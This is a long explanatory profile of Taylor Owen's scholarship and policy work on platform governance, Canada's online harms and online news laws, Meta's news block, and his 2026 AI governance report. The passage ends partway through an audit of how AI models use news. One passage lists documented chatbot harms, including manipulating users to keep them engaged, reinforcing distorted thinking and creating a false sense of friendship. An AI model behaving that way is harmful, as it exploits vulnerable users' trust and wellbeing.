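# Taylor Owen on AI governance, platform harms and democracy

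## Owen's early work on states, journalism and platforms, 2013 to 2020

Taylor Owen is a Canadian scholar of media and public policy. He argues that democratic governments, not technology companies, should set the rules for social media and consumer artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at Oxford. According to the Trudeau Foundation's profile *Taylor Owen*, he then directed research at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and taught at the University of British Columbia. He now holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications at McGill University in Montreal.

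Two terms recur in Owen's work. Platform governance means the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how large online platforms operate and to whom they answer. Gorwa's *What is platform governance?* (2019) examined both how companies such as Facebook govern through their own policies and the outside political forces that try to shape those policies. Online harms is a narrower term from Canadian policy for serious harms that online services spread or produce, such as child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and incitement to violence. Tworek and Owen's *Platform Governance in Canada*, a later set of policy briefs, placed online harms under content, one of its four domains alongside data, competition and infrastructure. A country could therefore pass an online harms law without addressing most of platform governance.

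### From the state to the network

Owen's early work focused on the state. In *Disruptive Power*, Owen (2015) argued that digital networks let individuals and loosely organized groups do things that had once required a state or large institution. He examined dissent, money, humanitarian aid, diplomacy and automated violence in turn.

Bitcoin is perhaps his clearest case. An ordinary currency needs a central bank to issue it and commercial banks to record who owns what, and states govern money largely by governing those institutions. Bitcoin replaces both with a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly under shared rules. A government can police the exchanges where people trade the coins, but there is no head office it can order to freeze an account or issue more coins, and a user with a grievance has nobody to sue. Utah Public Radio's *Disruptive Power in the Digital Age on Tuesday's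 Access Utah* (2015) introduced the book with the question of which new institutions could keep such power accountable and under the rule of law, and Owen has pursued that question ever since.

The publisher's description of *Disruptive Power* (2015), reproduced on 49th Shelf, opens with Anonymous, WikiLeaks, the Syrian Electronic Army, Edward Snowden, Bitcoin and the Arab Spring, a list that includes no technology companies. Within two years, technology companies had become Owen's main subject, which he came to through journalism.

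*Journalism After Snowden: The Future of the Free Press in the Surveillance State* (2016), a collection Owen co-edited, is named after the American intelligence contractor who in 2013 gave reporters documents on mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. A reporter can hardly keep a promise of anonymity to a source if an agency can collect the record of every call and message between them. Private companies hold many of those records, and at the Tow Center Owen studied what else newsrooms had handed over to the same companies.

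### How publishers came to depend on platforms

Emily Bell, who directed the Tow Center, wrote *The Platform Press* (2017) with Owen and colleagues. They drew on more than 70 interviews at publishers and platform companies over twelve months. In four rounds about three months apart, they also counted what a sample of news organizations posted to the main platforms. By the last round the sample had 14 organizations, including CNN, Fox News, BuzzFeed and the *Chicago Tribune*.

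The counts separate "native" posts, which a reader sees entirely inside the platform, from links to the publisher's own site. In the week of February 6, 2017, *The Huffington Post* posted 1,655 items and *The New York Times* posted 1,673, but 66 percent of *The Huffington Post*'s were native, compared with 16 percent of the *Times*'s. The *Times* sold subscriptions and needed readers to reach its paywall. *The Washington Post* put 96 percent of its Facebook links into Instant Articles, a format that hosted the whole story on Facebook. The *Times* had tried the format and dropped it.

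In exchange for reach, publishers gave up much of the data about their readers and some control over their journalism. Readers also often didn't know whose story they were reading. Facebook paid some publishers up to $5 million each to make live video, then ended the payments after 2016. Snapchat commented on one publication's logo and pressed another to focus on a particular genre. One publisher told the researchers that a story might not get assigned if the audience team expected it to do badly. Virtual reality and voice assistants seemed likely to extend platforms' influence over journalism, since few newsrooms could develop these technologies alone.

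Some of this is anecdote from people who spoke anonymously and had grievances of their own against the platforms. The counts of what publishers posted cannot show what they would have published otherwise. But the two kinds of evidence fit together well on dependence. Publishers said in interviews that they doubted the value of the arrangement, yet the counts show that they still posted in volume.

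It is less clear whether the platforms caused newspapers' financial trouble. According to figures used by Bell and colleagues, Google and Facebook took 76 percent of American digital advertising revenue in 2015. Yet Mark Thompson, then chief executive of *The New York Times*, told them that the internet itself was at fault, and that the hope of paying for good reporting with digital advertising "was always illusory." If he was right, restraining the two companies would not restore newspapers' lost revenue.

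Bell and her co-authors treated the "fake news" of the 2016 American election as a symptom of an advertising system that paid for attention however it was earned. Under that system, one Californian could make between $10,000 and $30,000 a month from invented stories. They were tentative about remedies. They suggested public funding on the model of the BBC, thought money from the platforms more realistic in the United States, and acknowledged that some reforms might need government action.

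### A program for Canada

By 2018 Owen was less tentative. In a May op-ed, excerpted in UBC News' *Data governance in the digital age* (2018), he wrote that a citizen's right to the data collected about them "radically changes the power dynamic of the platform economy." That summer he published a full program with Edward Greenspon, president of the Public Policy Forum, an Ottawa think tank.

In *Democracy Divided*, Greenspon and Owen described two developments that reinforced each other. A handful of companies had consolidated the open internet, and people who wanted to spread disinformation and hate had learned to exploit what those companies built. Platforms sold attention to advertisers, and falsehoods that stir emotion hold attention well. Greenspon and Owen compared the result to a polluted lake. They thought the aim should be to clean the water, though they also wanted to warn the bathers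 through large campaigns for civic literacy.

Their model for the cleaning was financial regulation after the crisis of 2008. Governments had not closed the markets or appointed officials to judge individual trades. They had required firms to limit the risks that could spread through the whole system. Greenspon and Owen wanted something similar for information, and offered more than twenty options, among them:

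- a public database of political advertisements, updated within 24 hours, that would show who paid, how much and whom the advertiser targeted;
- regular independent audits of algorithms, and labels on automated accounts;
- legal liability for platforms, on the same terms as publishers and broadcasters, for the content in their domains;
- a civil remedy for hate speech to replace section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which Parliament had repealed in 2013;
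- closer review of acquisitions by dominant companies, and a right for users to take their data to a competitor;
- power for the Privacy Commissioner to audit companies and penalize them.

Liability was the most drastic of these. A British House of Commons committee had suggested a separate, intermediate category for platforms, which Greenspon and Owen called unnecessary. But unlike a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, a platform would have to answer for billions of posts that nobody at the company had read. Owen soon became less sure of the position he and Greenspon had taken.

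### The case for platform governance

In *The Case for Platform Governance* (2019), Owen called for a governance system to limit the social costs of digital technology and hold its "new institutions of power democratically accountable." He had already explained his reasoning twice that year. In May he testified in Ottawa to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a self-selected group of parliamentarians from several countries, and McGill published his testimony as *Remarks by Taylor Owen* (2019). In October he wrote the introduction to *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), by Owen, Docquir and colleagues.

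The argument starts from harms that the companies do not bear. Owen identified social harms (a toxic public sphere, polarization, damage to mental health), economic ones (monopoly and barriers to new competitors) and democratic ones (less reliable information for voters and threats to elections). He compared platforms to shopping malls, which are open to the public but run for their owners' ends.

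He then told the Grand Committee that the cause lay in structure more than in bad actors. A service that earns money from attention rewards whatever spreads. One that earns money from personal data has reason to collect more of it and use it to influence behavior. Group messaging lets incitement spread where outsiders can't see it. Global scale pushes companies toward automated moderation, which makes mistakes. And the absence of regulation let a few firms monopolize the public sphere. Engineers could quickly change some of these things, such as how a feed ranks posts, but others, such as market concentration, require legislation, so a rule about content alone would not have satisfied him.

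If the business model is the cause, a company that regulates itself has to act against its own revenue. Owen said that shareholders expect growth, and that growth comes from the model that does the damage. He made a similar criticism of the Christchurch Call, a pledge that governments and companies made after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in New Zealand. In an op-ed excerpted in McGill University's *Taylor Owen in The Globe and Mail* (2019), he wrote that the pledge had "no enforceable mandates" and framed the problem too narrowly, around terrorism and hate speech.

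His proposals fell under content, data and competition. Governments could act on several at once, he told the committee. They could make targeted advertising transparent and in some cases suspend it, give people stronger rights over their data, block or undo acquisitions, and separate the ownership of a platform from the development of products that run on it. He put the delay down to a lack of political will. In the October introduction he sorted 14 policies by the risk of regulating and by the level at which governments should act:

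| Regulatory risk | Nationally led | International coordination | International collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Civic journalism; digital literacy | Advertising transparency; research | Fair taxation |
| Moderate | Limits on mergers and acquisitions | Identification of bots; modernized antitrust | Cybersecurity against misinformation; data portability and interoperability |
| High | Content moderation | Liability; data rights | Algorithmic accountability |

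The scheme is rough, as Owen acknowledged, and it conflicts in one place with his own text, which lists stronger data rights among the policies with limited risk. His position on liability also changed. In 2018 he and Greenspon had recommended outright that platforms carry a publisher's liability. In 2019 he told the Grand Committee that the old immunity was untenable but that he did not know which legal mechanism should replace it. He listed harmful speech and the governance of AI as equally unsettled.

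### Free expression and the evidence of harm

One of the sharper objections came from Pierre François Docquir, whose contribution to a collection by Owen and colleagues discussed proposals from the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19. He argued that laws like Germany's Network Enforcement Act make private companies apply criminal law under short deadlines and the threat of very heavy fines. Companies will then remove lawful posts to be safe, and the people who wrote them have little recourse. Docquir preferred a voluntary council that would review moderation against international human rights standards.

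Greenspon and Owen had anticipated the worry. They wrote that politicians should set the rules, that independent regulators, police, prosecutors and courts should apply them, and that the bar for acting against any kind of speech should be extremely high. Owen added in 2019 that governments had already outsourced the hard choices about speech to companies that look for whatever works at global scale. This reply is convincing for advertising disclosure and audits, which don't remove anyone's posts. It is much less convincing for publisher's liability, which would give platforms the motive for hasty removal that Docquir described.

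Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, argued that global rules can conflict with countries' democratic choices, because countries hold different and legitimate views about what people may say online. Haggart (2019), in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, concluded that international efforts should aim to let separate national regimes work side by side without any one dominating the rest. Owen's table is partly consistent with this, since it leaves content moderation to each country. But it assigns liability to international coordination, even though what a platform is liable for depends on what each country forbids.

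There was little evidence of how much harm the platforms had done. Greenspon and Owen noted the view that the threats were exaggerated and answered that companies had been promising for nearly a decade to fix the problems, against their own incentives. That argument concerns who should act and leaves the size of the problem open. Mark Zuckerberg had said that hoaxes were extremely unlikely to have changed the 2016 result, and Bell and colleagues themselves called this "almost certainly true." *Democracy Divided* relied mostly on American and British episodes, conceded that Canada was less polarized than some other democracies, and said that far too little was known about what happened on the platforms and what effect it had. It called for an independent body to monitor the Canadian information ecosystem continuously.

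### Legislators, listeners and a research center

Owen thought the Grand Committee might be a place to pursue the international part of his agenda. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, commissioned the 15 essays that follow his introduction to *Models for Platform Governance*. It also planned to bring scholars to Dublin in November 2019 to support the committee's work.

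The same think tank produced his podcast, *Big Tech*, which he began with the journalist David Skok. *The Platform Press* had quoted Skok describing publishers as "collateral damage in the war between these platforms." Owen also wrote for the international outlet Project Syndicate, whose page *Taylor Owen* lists an October 2020 essay with Oscar Jonsson on a three-part strategy against the ill effects of the platform economy.

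He founded the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill, where he based both his research and his policy work. He also took part in the Digital Democracy Project, which studied the 2019 federal election, and became co-chair of the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression.

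## Canada's online harms bill, the news block and election research, 2019 to 2025

The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression brought Owen's ideas closer to lawmaking. The Public Policy Forum launched it in 2020 as a three-year project. Owen's center at McGill ran the research, and the firm MASS LBP convened citizens' assemblies to work alongside the commissioners. The firm recruited the first assembly's 42 members by writing to 12,500 randomly selected households. Owen contributed to the commission's first report as a research partner and was one of its nine commissioners by the second.

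### From single posts to the risk of a whole service

The first commissioners, who included the former chief justice Beverley McLachlin, published their program in January 2021 as *Harms Reduction* (Anderson, Caron-Malenfant et al., 2021). They recommended that Parliament place platforms under a "duty to act responsibly" and create a regulator to enforce it. They also wanted mandatory data disclosure, an online tribunal for content disputes, a quick way to remove posts that put someone in imminent danger, and a council where companies and citizens would discuss moderation. They rejected German-style fixed deadlines for removing broad categories of content because they thought companies would take down too much.

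Six months later the federal government proposed such a deadline. Once a user flagged a post, a platform would have 24 hours to decide whether it was terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech, child sexual exploitation or an intimate image shared without consent. If it was, the platform would have to block it in Canada. Platforms would also have to monitor their services for such material and report some of it to the police and the intelligence service.

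The consultation drew 422 individual responses, and most favored some kind of federal law. But according to the Government of Canada's *What We Heard*, nearly all respondents thought 24 hours was too short for a careful decision, and most objected to the monitoring. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argued in its *Comments on the Federal Government's Proposed Approach to Address Harmful Content Online* (2021) that the only incentive was to remove content, and that this incentive would probably be unconstitutional.

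In March 2022 the government appointed 12 experts, including Owen, to help it start again. They proposed that services assess the risks they posed, take steps to reduce them, and report on what they had done, with each report informing the next assessment. An official looking into hate speech would ask whether a company's recommendation system was spreading such posts, what the company had changed, and whether the change had worked. The 2021 plan would have had the official ask whether the company removed a given post in time.

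The experts also agreed on a special duty to protect children and on a regulator that could audit and fine companies. But the Government of Canada's *Concluding Workshop Summary* records many disagreements. Some members wanted almost no mandatory removals, while others preferred removing too much to removing too little. They disagreed about private messages, proactive monitoring and whether the law should name specific harms. Patriquin (2022), in *Online-harms advisory panel's report reveals a struggle to define the problem*, took these disagreements as a sign of how hard the problem was even to describe. That seems right, and a risk-based law doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a company can't reduce the risk of harm until somebody has decided what counts as harm.

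It is hard to say how much of this was Owen's doing, partly because the expert group met under a rule against attributing views to individuals. The duty to act responsibly had already appeared in *Harms Reduction*, and Owen and the law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy sat on both the expert group and the second commission. But Britain was developing a similar system, and the experts consulted British, European and Australian officials. Owen was probably one of several people who brought the idea into government.

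By then Owen had moved away from the idea of holding platforms liable as publishers. *Final Report 2022* (Anderson, Chun and colleagues, 2022), which he signed, warned that strict liability for users' posts could lead to over-removal and censorship. The commissioners put more weight on transparency. They proposed three tiers of access to platform data: basic information for everyone, more for researchers and journalists, and sensitive data for a few projects with strong privacy safeguards. They also recommended audits of algorithms.

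### What Bill C-63 would have done

The government introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, on February 26, 2024. Part 1 covered social media services above a size that cabinet would set later, including livestreaming and pornography sites. Cabinet could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk. The bill did not cover search engines, private messages, or the app stores and web hosts that the experts had wanted to include. It also did not address AI chatbots.

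Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63*, set out the main duties:

- Under the duty to act responsibly, a company would have to reduce the risk that users encountered seven kinds of harmful content. The bill kept the five from 2021 and added the bullying of children and content that encourages them to harm themselves. Each company would publish a digital safety plan with its risk assessment, its countermeasures and evidence of how well they worked.
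- Under the duty to protect children, it would have to build in design features that regulations would specify, such as parental controls.
- Under the duty to make certain content inaccessible, it would have 24 hours to block child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Both the person who posted the material and the person who flagged it could ask for a review.

The bill kept the deadline for only two categories of content. Several of the experts had accepted a deadline for child sexual abuse material because no context could make the material acceptable. The bill did not require companies to search for harmful content, though regulations could require them to use technology to stop people from uploading child sexual abuse material.

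A Digital Safety Commission of three to five members would enforce these requirements, and an ombudsperson would help users. Cabinet would appoint the members for renewable terms of up to five years. Owen later cited an estimate that the new bodies would have about 330 staff when fully running. The commission would write many of the detailed rules, so in 2024 nobody could say how strict the system would be.

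According to Tech Policy Press' *An Overview of Canada's Online Harms Act*, the bill would also have required companies to describe their internal datasets in their safety plans and give accredited people access to some of them for research, education or advocacy. This was narrower than the three tiers Owen and his fellow commissioners had proposed, but it would have given outsiders a legal way to get data that companies could otherwise withhold.

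Part 1 of the bill regulated companies, but most of the opposition concerned Parts 2 and 3, which could punish individuals for what they said. Part 2 created a new hate crime offence, raised the maximum sentences for hate propaganda and let people seek court orders against others without a conviction. Part 3 let people bring human rights complaints over hate speech online. In *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act*, Owen (2026) called Part 1 "sound" and the rest a separate debate. He did not mention that he and Greenspon had recommended a civil remedy for hate speech in 2018, which is roughly what Part 3 offered.

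The justice minister agreed to split the bill in December 2024, but Parliament was prorogued the next month. That ended the session, and every unfinished government bill died, including C-63 and the general AI law in Bill C-27. Canada still had no online harms law after nearly six years of official promises.

### The Online News Act and Meta's block

A different platform bill, the Online News Act (Bill C-18), did become law on June 22, 2023. It requires large platforms to bargain with news publishers over payment for news, and in practice it applied to Google and Meta.

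Owen supported the Online News Act. In August 2022, he and Supriya Dwivedi wrote in Harvard's Nieman Lab that the bill was an example of other countries learning from Australia, which had passed a similar law in 2021. In November he testified about the bill to the House of Commons heritage committee, and a few days later he wrote that it would keep journalism alive while the industry adapted. When Meta cut off news for some Canadians, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published a comment that the big platforms "operate with a sense of impunity."

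Meta began the full block on August 1, 2023, and completed it by August 9. Canadians could no longer see or share links from any news outlet, Canadian or foreign, on Facebook or Instagram. Google had also threatened to remove news but won an exemption by agreeing to pay Canadian outlets $100 million a year.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a McGill-based group with Owen as principal investigator, measured the effects of Meta's news ban. Owen co-authored its first report, *When Journalism is Turned Off*, with Parker, Park and others. The report estimated that national outlets had lost about 64 percent of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85 percent. The technology blogger Nick Heer, who thought the report useful, quoted these figures in *Preliminary Findings on the Effects of Meta's News Ban in Canada*.

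The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared Canadian news outlets' posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X between May 26 and June 19, 2023, with their posts from the same weeks of 2024. It also included a survey of 1,463 adults in July 2024.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlets active on social media | 770 in 2023, 555 in 2024 |
| Local outlets that went silent | 212 of 713 |
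| Engagement lost on Facebook and Instagram | 85 percent |
| Engagement lost across all five platforms | 43 percent |
| Canadians who knew of the block | 22 percent |
| Facebook and Instagram users who still reported seeing news there | 36 percent |

Some people got around the block by slightly altering web addresses or posting screenshots of articles. In the political Facebook groups that the researchers followed, screenshots tripled in four months and drew as much engagement as news links had before. The researchers said that Meta should arguably fall under the Act after all, because so much news was still circulating.

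The loss of engagement is so large that it is hard to doubt, but other figures are weaker. The researchers used American ratios of views to engagement to estimate that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day. Some of the local outlets might have gone silent anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. Heer, in *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, was "underwhelmed" by the second report because it had no figures on how news websites and apps had fared. Without traffic or revenue data, the cost to publishers remains unknown. The Observatory also received part of its funding from Canadian Heritage, the department behind the Act.

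Meta's news block was still in place in early December 2026. In *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), BNN Bloomberg carried a report that Ottawa and Meta had nearly reached a deal before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial agreements with publishers and funded two journalism positions in return for an exemption from the Online News Act. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor, a union that represents media workers, told the minister that any deal worth less than Google's $100 million a year would be a step backwards.

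### Where Owen and Michael Geist disagreed

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was the law's most persistent critic and testified at the same committee hearing as Owen. They disagreed mainly about a few claims that can now be checked.

One question was whether Meta would carry out its threat to block news in Canada. Geist (2023) wrote in May that the threat might be serious. Many supporters of the law thought it was a bluff, because Facebook had blocked news in Australia in 2021 and restored it after about a week. Geist replied that the Canadian law and the timing were different. The Australian government could choose which companies to bring under its law, and it chose none once Facebook and Google had signed deals with publishers. The Canadian law applied to any company that met its criteria. Geist was right about Meta, which did block news, but Google settled,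 so the supporters were right about one of the two companies.

They also disagreed about who owed whom. Geist relayed Meta's complaint that the bill exposed it to unlimited liability for links, most of which publishers had posted themselves. One answer is that publishers depended on platforms, as Owen and Bell had documented in 2017. That dependence is evidence of unequal bargaining power, but it does not show that Meta needed the news. The Observatory's own results supported Geist's side on this point. A year into the block, 86 percent of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram every month and users engaged with the platforms much as before, so Meta had given up very little. Google's settlement also replaced open-ended bargaining with a fixed sum, which dealt with much of the complaint about unlimited liability.

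The day after the Online News Act became law, Geist called it a "legislative mess" with no clear winners and predicted that news outlets would lose their second most important source of referral traffic. The Observatory's figures fit that prediction, though they measure engagement rather than visits. The digital rights group OpenMedia went further and warned that the law would not produce "a single dollar" for news. That proved wrong, since Google now pays $100 million a year, but without traffic data it is unclear whether the money makes up for the audience outlets lost on Meta. The government no longer defends the law with much energy. Howard Law (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, quoted the culture minister as saying that it and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would."

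The two men were closer on Bill C-63. Geist wanted the government to drop the criminal and human rights provisions, and the split of December 2024 partly met that demand. He worried more than Owen did about the Digital Safety Commission's power. Owen considered a strong, independent regulator the most important thing the bill got right. The commission was never created, so nothing that happened by 2025 could show which of them was right about it.

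### What the election studies found

Owen's election research was more reassuring than his policy writing. In 2019 the Digital Democracy Project, a partnership of the Public Policy Forum and McGill, combined national surveys with social media data. Its researchers concluded that Canada was fairly resilient. Canadians trusted mainstream news, few read highly partisan sites, and polarization was lower than in the United States. Observatory researchers who studied the 2021 election found a lot of misinformation but no sign that it had decided the result.

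Surveys can show what people saw and believed, but not how they would have voted had they not seen it, so neither study could rule out small effects or effects in a few close districts. Still, neither supports the idea that online falsehoods were deciding Canadian elections. The better argument for Owen's program is that nobody could be sure without data the companies controlled.

By the federal election of April 2025, researchers had less access to platform data. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, the tool behind the Observatory's Facebook and Instagram figures, in August 2024, and Bill C-63, which included research access, had died. There was also less news to study. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy reported in *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* that news organizations' posts on X had fallen 55 percent since 2023, and that TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky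 had only partly filled the gap. During the campaign, Observatory researchers found Facebook advertisements that imitated news outlets to promote investment scams, which the real outlets could not correct on Facebook because of Meta's news block.

Owen sounded more worried that spring than the earlier studies would suggest. McGill University summarized a March interview in which he discussed how once-fringe disinformation had become mainstream. Both views can be true, because an election can be sound while the supply of reliable information gets worse, but the soundness of elections is much better documented.

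### Digital sovereignty in 2025

Meanwhile, the companies were moderating less. X had cut its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These changes fairly clearly supported Owen's doubts about self-regulation. In an April op-ed, he criticized the platforms' election-integrity measures for lacking transparency.

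Pressure from the Trump administration made regulation harder for Canada and led it to drop its digital services tax in 2025. Meta later said it expected trade talks to settle the news dispute too. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, saw the company's public optimism as itself a pressure tactic.

In April 2025 Owen responded by reframing his case for regulation. He and his McGill colleague Helen Hayes wrote that Canada's failure to regulate its digital space had become a matter of national security. They called for unified regulation to protect the country's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to set and enforce rules for the digital services its people use. The new framing may have won over people who cared little about content moderation, but a safety rule presented as a defense against American power is also easier for Washington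 to treat as a trade barrier.

In June 2025 Owen also joined a group of advisers to Gander, a Canadian social media app. A domestic platform would be easier for Canada to regulate and less exposed to American politics. But if it sold advertising, it would have the same incentives Owen had criticized at Facebook. Without advertising, it would need another source of revenue while persuading Canadians to leave the platforms their friends already used.

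## Owen's case for democratic regulation of AI, 2023 to January 2026

Owen thought the public could have a say over AI earlier than it had over social media, which most Canadians already used by the time Canada tried to govern it. At the ALL IN conference in Montreal in September 2024, he argued that private companies and governments had made most of the decisions about earlier technologies and had lost the public's trust as a result. Lowey (2024) reported in *Society must learn lessons from recent internet technologies* that Owen wanted citizens to help decide how to govern AI systems, how to introduce them, and whether some of them should exist at all.

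This went further than Owen's platform proposals, which mostly held companies accountable for services that people already used. It is also harder to carry out. A citizens' panel could sensibly decide whether a Canadian hospital should use AI to sort patients, but it would have far less say over a general-purpose model that a Californian company trains once and sells for thousands of uses. Sixteen months later, in his report to the federal government, Owen asked for citizens' assemblies and advisory councils that would contribute to AI policy, but not for the power to stop an AI system.

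Owen's center has tried the advisory version. It convened Gen(Z)AI, an assembly of about 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23, whose findings were heard in Ottawa, according to episode notes for *Machines Like Us*, the Globe and Mail podcast he hosts.

Lynnsey Chartrand, who manages Indigenous projects at the Quebec AI institute Mila, was less sure of the premise when she spoke on a panel with Owen in 2024. She said that preserving democracy can seem "a bit of a luxury" to people who are worried about schooling, health care and clean water. Indigenous people make up about five percent of Canada's population, so a representative assembly of 100 would have about five Indigenous members. Owen later suggested regular advisory councils with Indigenous people, which partly meets her objection.

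### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada had already tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died in January 2025. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. As first drafted, it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate.

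Owen objected to the content because he thought a country could do without such a general law, at least at first. In his 2026 report, he wrote that other governments had governed AI effectively through existing laws and narrower measures. He objected more strongly to how governments make such rules. In the 2024 talk, he complained that democratic governments in general were decreeing rules for new technologies instead of deliberating with citizens. AIDA, then still before Parliament, fits that description.

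Other critics went into more detail. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* criticized the federal industry department for trying to both promote and regulate AI, for consulting the public too little, and for leaving out workers' rights. The Assembly of First Nations warned that the government could be taken to court over the lack of nation-to-nation consultation, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill 'democratically illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations*. Wudrick (2024) thought that the bill was too broad and that AI was changing fast enough to make such laws obsolete before they took effect.

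Owen's alternative addresses some of these complaints better than others. An independent commission would separate the regulator from the department that promotes AI. But he proposed little for workers beyond human review of important automated decisions. A narrower law can also go out of date.

### Existential risk and present harms

Some people want AI laws mainly because they fear AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Owen has given them a platform without committing himself to their view. He and The Globe and Mail launched the podcast *Machines Like Us* on May 7, 2024. McGill University's *Machine Like Us Podcast Series* (2024) announced interviews every other Tuesday with entrepreneurs, lawmakers and scholars.

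One guest was Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI and who has warned since 2023 that it could end human civilization. The warning appears as Hinton's view in the notes to The Decibel's *Machines Like Us* episode with him. Owen asks what will become of us if we keep going down this path, but an interviewer could ask that whatever he believed.

Owen's own statements are mostly about harms that have already happened. In September 2024 he expected AI to affect the economy, democracy and society much as social media had. In January 2026 he listed problems that researchers had documented. Some chatbots responded badly to people in a mental health crisis, reinforced distorted thinking or created a false sense of friendship. Other systems spread disinformation, impersonated people, produced images of them without their consent or manipulated users to keep them engaged.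 He also acknowledged "genuine uncertainty" about AI's effects on the economy and society. He does not seem to have a settled view on the risk of extinction.

### The report to the AI Strategy Task Force

The government appointed Owen to its AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025, and McGill University's *Taylor Owen Appointed to Government of Canada AI Strategy Task Force* (2025) gave his subject as safe AI and public confidence. He wrote his report with Helen Hayes and published it on January 22, 2026. Owen (2026), in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, traced the harms to the corporate incentives behind AI systems, as he had done for platforms in 2019. He then set out three priorities:

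- Citizen safety. The Digital Safety Commission first proposed in Bill C-63 would oversee consumer AI as well as social media, with power to demand data, audit algorithms and penalize companies. Providers would assess and reduce risks before and after they release a system, and fraud would join the harms they had to address. They would also have to assess a product's effects on children and set privacy high by default, and chatbots would need a protocol for users in crisis, as California requires.
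- Information ecosystem integrity. Companies would label AI-generated content in forms that both people and machines can read, and disclose information about their training data. Researchers could study how people use chatbots, with secure facilities for sensitive data. The government would extend its support for journalism to a broader range of people who produce reliable information.
- Democratic legitimacy. People could delete their data or move it between services, including the record of whom they are connected to. They could have a human review an important automated decision and take complaints to an ombudsperson. Citizens' assemblies would advise on policy.

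Owen thought that amended versions of two bills, the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, could deliver most of this. He called them existing frameworks, though neither had become law. The privacy act and AIDA were both parts of Bill C-27, so he was in effect proposing to keep the privacy act and drop AIDA. He argued that officials could adapt sections they had already written, act quickly on harms people were already suffering, and gain experience of regulating AI while the public debated what should come next. He conceded that the two acts "may at some point fall short and demand stand-alone AI regulation."

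The online harms bill did not fit chatbots well. Section 54 of Bill C-63 concerned the risk that users would encounter harmful content on a service, which suits a site full of other people's posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies. Owen worried about chatbots reinforcing distorted beliefs and creating a false sense of friendship. These harms can build up over weeks of messages, none of which an official would call harmful content. To cover them, Parliament would have to change the bill's list of harms as well as its list of companies. The privacy bill needed less work because it already required companies to explain automated decisions that significantly affect people.

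Owen also had a stake in one of his recommendations. He wanted an independent monitoring body or observatory to arrange researchers' access to data from platforms and chatbots, and he is principal investigator of a group that does such monitoring. The recommendation is still sensible, given how much data researchers lost when Meta closed CrowdTangle, but Parliament would benefit from hearing it from others too.

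### From low trust to regulation

Owen based much of his case to the government on polls. Several came from companies, and he added results from his center's research during the 2025 election.

| Pollster | What Canadians told them |
|---|---|
| KPMG | 46 percent trust AI systems; 32 percent think the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Telus | 70 percent think AI poses serious risks that society is not ready for; 88 percent support stronger governance; 1 percent trust AI to operate independently |
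| Leger | 85 percent want government oversight; 78 percent fear false information in elections; 70 percent worry about their children using chatbots |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 89 percent worry about their privacy |
| Owen's center | 80 percent worry about misleading AI-generated content; 80 percent want penalties for AI-generated disinformation |

Owen argued that the government's plans to spread AI are risky without public confidence. Technical fixes may not make AI trustworthy, or may not convince people that it is. In that case, people need to be able to trust the institutions that govern AI, and those institutions must be able to hold companies to account.

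The distrust is well documented, and KPMG and Telus, which both sell AI services, have no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The later steps of the argument have less evidence. Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* cites a 2025 Leger survey in which nearly six in ten Canadians had used an AI tool, so distrust doesn't stop many people from trying one. In BNN Bloomberg's *Canada is a leader in AI research but a laggard in adoption* (2025), Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, said instead that businesses were slow to adopt AI because owners were unsure what it would do for their bottom line. If he is right, a law on chatbot safety would not change many of their minds. A poll taken at one moment also cannot show whether trust rises once a country regulates AI.

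Trust is also a doubtful goal in itself, since a law that led people to trust AI more than it deserved would do harm. It seems simpler and better to argue from the same polls that if 85 percent of people want oversight, a democratic government has a reason to provide it, whether or not it leads more people to adopt AI. The government would still have to decide which regulator to create and what it may spend. Members of a citizens' assembly can weigh such costs, which people answering a survey rarely have to do.

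### How AI models use the news

Two months after the Task Force report, Bridgman and Owen (2026) published *AI News Audit*, a study that is relevant to Owen's second priority. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

They first turned off web search and asked about 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026, a third of them in French. Without search, a model could know about a story only from its training. The models showed at least some knowledge in 74 percent of responses about events before their training cutoffs, and accuracy dropped sharply for later events. Of the knowledgeable responses, 92 percent credited no source at all. (The lower figure of 82 percent, which Owen also used, covers all responses about events before the cutoffs, including those where a model knew nothing and sent the user to a news outlet.)

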